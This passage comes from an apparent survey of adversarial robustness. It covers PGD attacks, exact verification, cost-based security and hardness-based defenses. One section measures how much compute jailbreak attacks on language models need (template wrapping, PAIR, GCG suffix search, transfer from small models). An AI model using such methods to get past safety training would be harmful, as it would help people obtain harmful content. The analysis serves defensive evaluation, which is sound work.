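Results from five images are much weaker evidence about the rest of the test set. If a tenth of all images had a higher peak that only one start in several thousand reached, a random sample of five images would miss all of them 59% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger values could exist.

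An exact solver can check whole test sets, at least for small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a solver for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The solver treats each ReLU as either on or off. Once every ReLU's setting is fixed, the network is linear and easy to search. The solver also rules out large groups of settings at once. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

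For a small MNIST network trained with PGD, the solver determined for every test image whether a perturbation within ε = 0.1 could cause an error. The true error rate under attack was 9.74%, while PGD found 9.03%, missing 71 of the 10,000 images. The gap was much larger for a network trained to be easy to certify, with ε at 0.4, where the true rate was 48.98% and PGD found 39.22%, a difference of 976 images.

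PGD was far more likely to miss adversarial examples when the smallest change that fools the model was close to ε, probably because the examples then occupy only a thin part of the allowed region and fewer random starts lead to them. This suggests a way to build a network that only appears robust when tested with PGD, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the limit. The conjecture therefore can't hold for all networks, and at best describes those that adversarial training tends to produce.

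In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that, for two-layer networks with random, untrained weights, projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, with high probability. The theorem requires a small ε, and the number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as the number of input values to the power 2.5. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 500 million units, ignoring constant factors. They also found that the peaks cluster more tightly when the inputs are scaled down, which may partly explain the clustering in the 2017 experiment. The theorem supports the claim that PGD climbs quickly, but it doesn't establish that trained networks lack rare, much higher peaks.

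### How the conjecture has fared

Public challenges provided the best long-running test. In *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues released an adversarially trained network and ranked the attacks that other researchers submitted. They did the same for a second network in *cifar10 challenge* (2017). The table gives each network's accuracy under attack.

| Network | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Best entry |
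|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 92.52% (100 steps) | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 88.00% (August 2021) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 47.04% (20 steps) | 45.21% (10 restarts) | 44.71% (as of August 2018) |

Neither network's accuracy collapsed. On MNIST, nearly four years of new attacks gained only 1.6 percentage points over PGD with 50 restarts. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2018 was itself a first-order method, which *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) presents as the first to outperform PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. It beat PGD with restarts by half a percentage point. The conjecture sets no threshold for "significantly better", so it is unclear whether that qualifies. But the results suggest that a single run is not enough, since the best MNIST attack found errors on 4.5% of images that one run of PGD had missed.

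Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 depart from the conjecture in different ways. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) compared ordinary PGD with a version that changes the loss to aim at each wrong label in turn, using the same number of gradients for both. Ordinary PGD tended to do better on the MNIST network, where restarts mattered much more than the choice of loss. The version with the changed loss did better on CIFAR-10. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that the loss greatly affects PGD's success and that no single loss is reliable. The 2017 experiment could not have shown this, because it measured how tightly the values of one loss cluster, and an image with a lower value of that loss may still be the one that fools the model.

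The evidence for the conjecture is stronger when gradient-based attackers get a lot of computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, ran two forms of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each, followed by AutoAttack. They then searched the on-off settings of the ReLUs for adversarial examples these attacks had missed. Of the 9,794 images that one adversarially trained MNIST network classified correctly, the first attacks broke 1,576 and a verifier certified 8,171 as robust. That left 47 undecided, so the first attacks missed at most 3% of the vulnerable images. The new search broke 20 of the 47. On a second MNIST network it broke 32 of 616 undecided images, but the other 584 remained undecided, so it is unclear what share of the vulnerable images the first attacks missed.

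The clearest failures involve attacks that use no gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected attackers with less information to be weaker, and said their guarantee would be even stronger against them. But *Square Attack* (2019), which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, did better than white-box attacks on adversarially trained MNIST models. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* reports an attack without gradient descent that matched PGD or found significantly more errors.

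The gap was widest for budgets measured in $\ell_2$ distance, which the MNIST network's training had not covered. Using PGD, Mądry and colleagues had found quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5, while Square Attack brought accuracy close to zero at 2.5. Adversarial training had reduced the network's first layer to a few filters that output zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. This probably explains the gap, because a gradient can't pass through a unit that is stuck at zero. The problem seems less common on colour images. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that Square Attack was weaker than 500-step PGD against most defenses on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

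Later papers have often treated the conjecture as settled. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) cites it as a reason to build a new defense on PGD training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation, which is more than they claimed. Most of the evidence for the conjecture comes from networks trained on PGD examples. A designer who adds a cleaning step, random noise or another new component can't assume that the peaks of the loss still have similar heights, and has to test the defense with other attacks to find out.

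## The case for measuring security by the cost of an attack

Another way to limit an attacker is to allow any method and measure the time, money and computation the attack takes. A defense would then be secure if breaking it takes more of these than the attacker has, or more than the result is worth. On this view, a successful attack that runs longer does not automatically refute a defense, because the extra computation it needs is part of the protection.

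In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney make a simple version of this argument. Their defense replaces each ReLU in a trained network with a JumpReLU, without retraining the network. A JumpReLU sets negative inputs to zero, as a ReLU does, and also positive inputs below a threshold that the designer chooses. They assume the attacker has limited computation, without saying how limited, and count it as a gain that PGD needs more steps to fool the edited network. Each step also takes longer. Seven steps of PGD against a wide residual network took about four minutes before the edit and five after.

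That is a small obstacle. At the speed assumed earlier for WRN-28-10, if each step took a quarter longer, a 1,000-step attack on one image would take one second of GPU time instead of about 0.8. Gradient masking may be part of the reason the attack needs more steps, since the jump has no slope for PGD to follow. Adversarial examples made on a network with a low threshold also worked on networks with a higher one, so an attacker could create them on an easier version of the network and use them against the harder one.

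### Where unlimited computation does not help

Erichson and colleagues' remark that unlimited computation breaks any defense is false for any image that has a certificate. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can lower the total only so far:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

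If the absolute values of the weights sum to 50 and ε is 0.03, the total can fall by at most 1.5, so an image with a total of 2 will still be classified as a cat however long the attacker works.

Deep networks need more elaborate proofs, but the conclusion is the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a verifier on an adversarially trained MNIST network and certified most of the digits that the network classified correctly. No amount of computation will find an adversarial example within the perturbation budget for the certified digits. Erichson and colleagues rightly say that a large enough change will break their defense, but that requires a larger perturbation budget, not more computation.

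Training a network to be certifiable usually lowers its accuracy. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to be certifiable at ε = 2/255. It classified 66.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. Most designers therefore work without certificates, and an attacker with enough computation may well find an error on most images despite their defenses.

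### Possible attacks and feasible attacks

The best case for measuring security by the cost of an attack rests on the fact that real attackers have limited budgets. It holds even if some defenses can't be broken. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, rates safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. A safe that takes half an hour to break into is still useful if a guard passes every ten minutes.

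An attack that succeeds with probability $p$, brings the attacker a gain $V$ and costs $C$ is worth attempting only if

$$pV>C.$$

A spammer who earns a hundredth of a cent from each image that gets past a filter will lose money if each evasion costs half a cent, so the filter stops the spammer even if every attack would succeed. The same half cent wouldn't deter someone trying to get a forged cheque for $1,000 past a bank's scanner. A limit on cost therefore has to be based on what the attacker stands to gain, and the same defense can be secure in one use and worthless in another.

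In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make the cheapest attack expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. People who measure security by cost can still accept the example in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* of an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one, since hardly any attacker would give up over nine extra seconds. They disagree with people who don't measure security by cost about an attack that takes ten years.

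### Adding time to the perturbation budget

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, put time directly into the threat model. They argued that an attack which needs days to alter one input is of little use against a system that works in real time. They then took well-known attacks apart into components, such as the loss, the method of updating the input and the random restart, and recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They scored each attack by the budget it used up:

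$$B=d+\theta T,$$

where $d$ is the size of the change to the input, $T$ is the time needed to compute it and θ sets how much time matters. The usual threat model has θ = 0. Sheatsley and colleagues tried values up to 2.

Suppose one attack needs a change of 0.10 and 0.20 units of time to fool a model, and another needs a change of 0.20 but only 0.05 units of time. At θ = 0 the score is the change alone, so the first attack is better, with 0.10 against 0.20. At θ = 1 the score is the change plus the time, so the second is better, with 0.25 against 0.30.

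How often such reversals happened depended on how Sheatsley and colleagues measured distance. On MNIST, the ranking of attacks hardly changed with θ for $\ell_\infty$ distance, which most of the results described so far use. When distance was the number of pixels changed, giving time any weight at all reordered the attacks considerably. For straight-line distance, the ranking shifted gradually as θ rose. An evaluator who uses $\ell_\infty$ budgets and ignores time would therefore pick much the same attacks as one who accounts for time.

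Adding the two quantities lets an attacker trade one for the other. A fast attack could use almost the whole budget on distance and make changes large enough to alter the correct label. Separate limits on distance and time avoid this. The right value of θ would also change with the hardware, since a GPU that is twice as fast halves $T$.

Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 defended and undefended networks and plotted accuracy separately against the perturbation budget ε and the attack's strength, meaning its number of steps or queries. They give the example of two defenses that both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100, and call the second more resistant.

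Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of two defenses can depend on the attack's settings. In their example, TRADES, a form of adversarial training, beat the standard form at ε = 0.05 but lost to it at ε = 0.15. They report similar reversals when the number of steps varies. If one defense keeps 60% accuracy after 10 steps but 20% after 1,000, and another keeps 50% and then 45%, a 10-step test ranks them the wrong way round for anyone facing an attacker who can run 1,000 steps. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend publishing whole curves instead of single figures. Someone who puts no limit on the attacker's computation can also use such a curve, by looking only at the accuracy after the most steps.

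### Risk as a function of computation

*Risk Under Pressure* contains the most detailed attempt to measure how much computation an attacker needs to make a language model comply with harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs) and report them in trillions (TFLOPs). They chose this unit because it does not depend on the GPU or the software and puts very different attacks on one scale. A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations.

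They tested three attacks, each for at most ten steps:

- **JailBroken** wraps the request in a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play or an encoding. A step consists of one response from the target and one verdict from a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that decides whether the response is harmful.
- **PAIR** adds another language model, which rewrites the request after each refusal.
- **Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)** is the white-box search described earlier, which appends a string of tokens to the request.

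With $M$ standing for the target and $J$ for the judge, the computation per step for the template attack and GCG is

$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J,$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}}=(128+3)\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{opt}}+c_{\text{template}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's response, $L_J$ is the length of the text the judge reads, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request with its added string. The 128 is the number of candidate strings GCG tries per step, and the 3 covers the backward pass and some overhead. For a target with 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens of text, the search alone takes about 183 TFLOPs per step.

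A risk-compute curve plots risk, the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, against the average computation spent per request. Suppose an attack on four requests uses 10 TFLOPs per step on each. It succeeds on the first request after one step, the second after two and the third after four, and never succeeds on the fourth. After one step, the risk is 25% and the average computation is 10 TFLOPs. After two steps, the risk is 50% and the average is 17.5 TFLOPs, because the attacker stopped working on the first request once it succeeded. After four steps, the risk is 75% and the average is 27.5 TFLOPs. The main summary figure is the average computation at which risk first reaches 50%, which is 17.5 TFLOPs here.

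Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this to three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, using 200 harmful requests and ten repetitions. The GPU times below assume 40 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier estimates for image classifiers.

| Model size (parameters) | Templates: compute to 50% risk | GPU time | GCG: compute to 50% risk | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 TFLOPs | 0.2 s | 20.0 TFLOPs | 0.5 s |
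| 3 billion | 13.4 TFLOPs | 0.3 s | 173.7 TFLOPs | 4.3 s |
| 7 billion | 22.8 TFLOPs | 0.6 s | 399.7 TFLOPs | 10 s |

The computation needed for GCG rose twentyfold with model size, while that for the template attack less than tripled. A second set of 100 requests, partly overlapping the first, gave nearly the same pattern. The success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% for GCG but only from 99% to 94% for templates.

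Measuring the compute an attack needs can distinguish cases that have the same success rate. On the untuned version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, but GCG took 59.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk and templates took 9.2. The compute needed for the template attack rose to 52.4 TFLOPs after the developers trained the model on example answers, then fell by about half, to 25.7, after two more stages of training.

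### How much protection the figures represent

At two dollars per GPU hour, 10 seconds of GPU time cost about half a cent. The experiments were slower than the table suggests. On an Nvidia L40S GPU, a full GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours, or 54 to 180 seconds per request, and a template run took 9 to 18 seconds per request. These runs continued for up to ten steps instead of stopping at 50% risk. Even at 180 seconds, an attack costs only ten cents per request, which might deter the spammer but would not deter anyone who wants instructions for a serious crime.

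The running times also differ far less than the operation counts. GCG's longest run took about three times as long as its shortest, although the computation to 50% risk differed twentyfold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Small models probably left much of the GPU idle. The factor that converts FLOPs into time or money therefore seems to vary with the model, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that it is fixed for given hardware. They acknowledge, however, that FLOPs ignore memory speed, delays and how well the work divides among processors.

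Much of the contrast between the two attacks comes from how the judge's compute is counted. The reported total for the template attack on the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge's stated input of about 2,000 tokens would imply 32 TFLOPs per verdict, four times that total. Working back from the total, a verdict must have taken about 8 TFLOPs, while the small model's response took about 0.25. The judge therefore accounts for nearly all of the total, and its compute stays the same when the target grows. Without the judge, which an attacker who reads the answers doesn't need, the template attack's compute would have risen from about 0.25 to 7 TFLOPs as the target grew, or nearly thirtyfold.

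By the same estimate, both attacks took about one step to reach 50% risk on the smallest model and about two on the largest. Most of the twentyfold rise for GCG occurs because a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much computation to run. The defender's computation rises in the same proportion, so this is weak protection, although some designers slow attackers down on purpose.

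A work factor also depends on the attack that needs the least computation, as it does in cryptography. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this is the template attack, at 22.8 TFLOPs, and the 400 TFLOPs for GCG are irrelevant to anyone who can use a template. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B, another open model, raised the computation needed to break it by 43% with PAIR and 16% with templates, but made it easier to break with GCG. Under GCG, risk on the original model never reached 50% within ten steps, while on the safety-trained version it reached 50% at 189 TFLOPs. The template attack still needed the least computation of the three, so the extra training raised the work factor by 16%.

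The limit of ten steps makes some models look safer than they may be. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite when risk stays below 50% for all ten steps, as it did for GCG on the original Qwen3-4B, where 36% of requests succeeded. But ten steps test only 1,280 candidate strings, half a percent of the 256,000 in GCG's original setting. The infinite values are therefore as doubtful as a 10-step test of an image classifier. The attacks also weren't adapted to particular defenses, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found adaptive attacks far more successful.

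Finally, the 50% figure describes a collection of requests. If half of them succeed immediately and the rest never do, the figure is low, even though no budget would help an attacker who wants one of the requests that never succeed. With templates, the cost for the safety-trained Qwen3-4B varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so an attacker with some choice of target would face a lower cost than the average.

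### Offline computation and queries

The operator of a deployed system can control how many queries an attacker makes, but not how much computation the attacker does offline. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares attacks on language models by giving each the same number of calls to the target. It argues against using total FLOPs because they combine resources with different practical limits, and because outsiders usually don't know how many operations a closed model performs. *AttackBench* also caps queries, but to compare white-box attacks rather than to describe a real limit.

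The cost of an attack depends on which queries it sends as well as how many. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter has to send many versions that the filter flags as banned, and each may lead to slower service or a suspended account. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) found that existing attacks that use only the filter's decision send large numbers of flagged queries. The paper's redesigned attacks sent between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer, though some needed many more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that unflagged queries also add to the cost, since these stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones.

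*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. Suppose an attack needs 500 flagged queries, the operator suspends an account after five, and a new account costs a dollar. Each adversarial example then costs at least $100, far more than any of the GPU bills above. Suspending accounts sooner would raise the cost further, but it would also lock out more honest users whose images the filter flags by mistake.

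A high query limit may provide no protection. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 queries per image against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The NES attack left accuracy at 65.5%, but NATTACK reduced it to 48.6%, almost as low as the 48.3% under a 20-step white-box attack. For a network that adds random noise, accuracy was 79.7% under NES, 48.6% under NATTACK and 23.5% under the white-box attack. Testing with NES alone would have made the query limit look like strong protection for both networks.

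In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) build a limit on queries into a proof. Their defense trains $M$ classifiers that each answer only +1 or −1. For each classifier, a coin toss assigns each class +1 or −1, which gives every class a random string of $M$ signs that the server keeps secret. To label an image, the server compares the $M$ answers with these strings and picks the class whose string is closest. If even that string differs from the answers in more than a share $r$ of its signs, the server declines to answer, which counts as a successful defense.

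Shi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data and the training method but not the coin tosses. This meets a condition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which allows a defense some secrets as long as the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Shi and colleagues also limit the number of rounds of queries. The attacker may send many queries in a round but sees the answers only after sending them all, so it can't use one answer to choose another query in the same round.

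The proof covers a single round. It assumes that any permitted change to an image fails to flip at least a share δ of the random classifiers that separate the true class from the attacker's target. The attacker's chance of success is then below

$$e^{-2M(\delta/2-r)^2}.$$

With δ = 0.3 and $r$ = 0.05, the bound is 13.5% for 100 classifiers and 0.0045% for 500. Five times as much work for the defender thus lowers the bound by a factor of about 3,000. The number of classifiers, $M$, therefore behaves much like a security parameter, which defenses for neural networks otherwise tend to lack.

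Shi and colleagues introduce their threat model with limits on both running time and queries, but the assumption behind their bound does not restrict running time. Extra offline computation does not reveal the coin tosses, and the server controls how many answers it returns. That control is a much firmer basis for a limit than a guess about the attacker's GPUs, but it offers no protection once someone obtains the weights.

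The experimental support is weaker than the proof. On CIFAR-10 the assumption failed for many images when the attacker targeted the frog class, which the random classifiers seemed to recognise separately from the rest. Shi and colleagues also tested their defense against ten rounds of queries, but the attacker trained only a simple two-layer substitute network and used the one-step fast gradient sign method on it. Their threat model excludes attacks that choose 10,000 or more queries one after another. To enforce this, an operator would have to limit the total number of queries or delay the answers, because the operator cannot tell from a single query whether it depends on earlier ones.

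### Cheaper attacks, reuse and transfer

The measured work of any attack is an upper bound on the true work factor, because someone may find an attack that takes less. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports a new search method that got past Hidost, a malware detector, with as few as 427 queries, where a simpler random search had needed at least 1,131 against the same detector. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) found that a new attack on language models succeeded more often than older ones while using fewer FLOPs, and that its advantage was larger against stronger defenses.

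An evaluator can also overstate the cost of an attack by using computation that achieves little. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack similar to GCG, in which trying more candidates per step soon brought diminishing returns. A real attacker would stop at that point or try something else. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real intruder using gradients to escape detection. It considers simple changes that need no knowledge of the model more practical. The cost of a gradient attack may therefore be a poor estimate of the cost of breaking such a system.

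The most efficient attack on one model may not be the most efficient on another. In one MNIST comparison by Sheatsley and colleagues, the ten best attacks on a normally trained network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. A designer who tests a model with attacks that worked well on other models can easily overestimate the cost of attacking it.

Reuse is a more basic difficulty, because it changes what the cost is per success. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on systems that learn by trial and error, separates the cost of preparing an attack from the cost of running it. If an attacker uses the same preparation $n$ times, the cost per use is

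$$C_{\text{use}}=\frac{C_{\text{prep}}}{n}+C_{\text{run}}.$$

A universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many inputs, needs no further computation once the attacker has found it. If finding one takes ten GPU hours, or $20, and the attacker applies it to 100,000 images, each use costs a fiftieth of a cent. The spammer from the earlier example may not need a universal pattern. Half a cent is too much to spend on one delivery, but it is negligible if the same altered image goes to a million people.

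*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) also counts total FLOPs and acknowledges this gap. A table of ready-made prompts copied from the internet would count as a zero-FLOP attack, and some published attacks start from prompts that took their designers a lot of unrecorded work. A security claim based on attack cost therefore needs to state whether it covers only the first attacker or everyone who copies the result. Defenders can limit reuse by blocking a known image or prompt, so the damage depends on how quickly they notice it and how easily the attacker can produce a variant.

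Transfer also lowers the cost of an attack, because the attacker computes on a smaller or more accessible model and then tries the result on the real target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to make attack strings on a small model and tried them against Qwen3-8B. Their results list the small model as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, although their description of the set-up names a larger one. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded on 15% of requests in the first set and 6% in the second. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Each search step on the small model takes roughly a sixteenth of the computation it would take on the target, and the target's operator sees only the finished attempts.

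Transferred attacks are much less reliable, which limits how much they weaken a defense. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a 20-step white-box attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Examples made on a different, adversarially trained network left its accuracy at 70.3%. But an attacker who needs only one success can try many requests or images. At a 15% success rate, ten independent attempts produce at least one success about 80% of the time.

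Cryptographers face most of these problems too, but they can rely on a work factor because they leave an enormous margin. If someone cut the computation needed to search for a 128-bit key by a factor of a trillion, the machine described earlier would still need about ten million years. By contrast, a twentyfold improvement to GCG would let it attack the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with as little computation as it now needs for the smallest Qwen2.5, and the template attack already needs only about that much.

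## The case for robustness based on computational hardness

Some researchers have asked whether a classifier could be as hard to attack as a well-designed cipher. Adversarial examples would still exist within the perturbation budget, and an attacker with unlimited computation could find them, but no real attacker could.

Digital signatures already rely on computational hardness. A signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message, and anyone can check it with the verification key. A valid signature exists even for messages the signer has never seen. If signatures are 500 bits long, a forger could find one by trying all $2^{500}$ strings, but that number has 151 digits. Security rests on the belief that no faster method makes forgery feasible. Unlike the first-order adversary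 of Mądry and colleagues, a forger may use any method that runs in polynomial time.

### A classifier that checks signatures

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can have this property. They start with any classifier $h$ that is usually right but that an attacker can fool by flipping a few bits of the input. They then build a related task as follows:

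1. Take an example $x$ from the original task and generate a fresh pair of keys for it.
2. Sign $x$ with the secret key, which gives the signature σ.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that a reader can recover the key even after someone flips many of its bits.
4. Join $x$, σ and the encoded key $[vk]$ into one input, with the same correct label as before.

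The new classifier checks the signature before it answers:

$$h'(x,\sigma,[vk])=\begin{cases}h(x)&\text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }x\text{ under }vk,\\ \star&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The symbol ★ means "tampered". An attacker wins by changing an input within the budget so that the classifier gives it a wrong label other than ★. A ★ on an unaltered input counts as an ordinary error.

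An attacker who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the classifier then gives $x$ its old label or answers ★. An attacker who changes $x$ would have to forge a valid signature for the new version. The attacker could avoid forgery by generating a new key pair and signing with it, but swapping in the new key would change more bits of the code than the budget allows.

Suppose $h$ errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 90% when an attacker may flip 20 bits. Signatures have 500 bits, and the code can correct up to 10,000 flipped bits. An efficient attacker who may change 10,000 bits causes errors on only about 5% of inputs. An unbounded attacker can flip the 20 bits, search for a signature that matches the altered input and write it in, which takes at most 520 changes and causes errors on 90% of inputs. In general, if $h$ has an error rate of α on ordinary inputs and β under attack,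 the new classifier's error rate is at most α plus a negligible amount against efficient attackers and at least β against unbounded ones.

A car that has to act on a road sign may not be able to use the answer ★, so Garg and colleagues also give a version that always chooses between two labels. Each input carries many copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling every copy, which exceeds the budget, but can turn a 0 into a 1 by forging a single signature. An unbounded attacker can therefore fool the classifier on every input labelled 0, or half of all inputs, while an efficient attacker almost never succeeds. But the label in this version only records whether a signature is valid, so the method no longer protects an existing classifier.

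### Why a gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones against some classifier, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, must contain problems that are hard even on average.

In the proof, Garg and colleagues train the classifier, draw a test example, and write the statement "some input within the budget gets a wrong label" as a formula with true-or-false variables. A solution to the formula is an adversarial example. With the error rates above, at least 90% of these formulas have a solution, but an efficient algorithm solves only about 5%. Garg and colleagues then combine many formulas into larger ones. These almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

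The argument assumes that a computer can efficiently generate examples of the task and measure distances. If every problem in NP also had a fast algorithm, unlimited computation would give an attacker no real advantage over an efficient attacker. A defense based on hardness therefore needs an assumption like those in cryptography. Garg and colleagues leave open whether such a defense would in turn provide one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and can be used to build digital signatures.

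### What ordinary images lack

The construction needs someone to sign each input before the attacker can change it. A camera could sign its photographs, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the scene before the camera records it. A spammer who makes an image from scratch can sign it too, because each input in the construction carries its own key. A fixed key from a trusted signer would stop the spammer, but the system would then have to reject every image from anyone else.

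A signature also covers the exact bits of an image, so if an honest user resizes or compresses a photograph, the signature no longer matches and the classifier outputs ★. The method protects images against alteration but does not improve how the network recognises them, so the classifier inside the wrapper is as easy to fool as before.

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is artificial. They reply that nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robustness at all. They also argue that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its size, so other tasks could have a gap too. They leave open whether natural problems such as image classification have one.

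For some kinds of data, the answer is no. Two of the same researchers, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied inputs whose $n$ values are independent of one another, with distance measured as the number of values changed. They proved that an efficient attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from μ to ρ while changing on average at most

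$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

values. The attack goes through the values one at a time. At each, it fills in the rest of the input at random many times to estimate how likely an error is. If some new value would raise that likelihood enough, the attacker uses it. The attacker also replaces a value that would lower the likelihood, and leaves the others alone. This requires only the ability to query the classifier, look up correct labels and draw fresh examples.

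The bound for raising the error rate from 10% to 99% is about 46,000 changes in an input with a million values, or 4.6% of them. For an input with 3,072 values, such as a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 2,550 changes, or 83%, which is not a small perturbation. The theorem doesn't apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and it doesn't cover $\ell_\infty$ budgets. It also doesn't contradict the signature construction, since a signature depends on the whole of $x$.

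### The complexity of attacking and defending

Neither result covers ordinary neural networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies how hard it is, in the worst case, to attack or defend ReLU networks. It proves that deciding whether a given network has an adversarial example within the budget is NP-complete, meaning the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

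The attack problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network once and measuring the distance. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, Marro and Lombardi build ReLU networks that evaluate logical formulas. When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes "and" because it is 1 only if both are 1, and $1-a$ computes "not". Every other logical operation can be built from these two.

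A network that classifies two-pixel images can encode the formula "at least one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and at least one is false". Both pixels start grey at 0.5, and the attacker may move each by up to 0.5. The network treats a pixel above 0.5 as true and any other as false. It labels the starting image 0, and any other image 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it doesn't. Pixel values of 0.9 and 0.2 make the formula true, so that image is an adversarial example. Finding one is easy with two variables, but the same construction works for formulas with thousands. A fast attack that worked on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

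The designer's problem is harder still. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether some setting of a network's parameters makes it robust, even on a single image, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP problem could be solved in one step. Complexity theorists widely believe it contains problems harder than any in NP.

The difference comes from the form of the two questions. An attacker asks whether there is an input that fools the network:

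$$\exists\,x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\; f(x')\neq f(x),$$

where $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within ε of $x$. A designer asks whether there are parameters θ that no input can fool:

$$\exists\,\theta\;\;\forall\,x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\; f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x).$$

Even checking one proposed setting of the parameters θ is as hard as the attacker's whole task, because the designer has to rule out every possible attack. In the proof, the parameters represent some of a formula's variables and the pixels represent the rest. The designer has to choose parameters that make the formula false whatever pixels the attacker chooses.

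The problem also restricts which parameters are valid. Without this restriction, the designer could set every weight to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust because it would give every image the same label.

Marro and Lombardi offer this asymmetry as a reason attackers keep breaking new defenses. The asymmetry fits that history, but so do simpler explanations. Many of the broken defenses relied on gradient masking, and their designers had tested them with weak attacks.

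### Reversing the asymmetry at inference time

The theorem about designers concerns parameters fixed during training, so it does not cover a defender who computes something new for each input. Marro and Lombardi demonstrate this with a method called Counter-Attack, in which the defender attacks each incoming input. If the attack finds a differently labelled input within ε, the system flags the original input and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise it returns the network's label.

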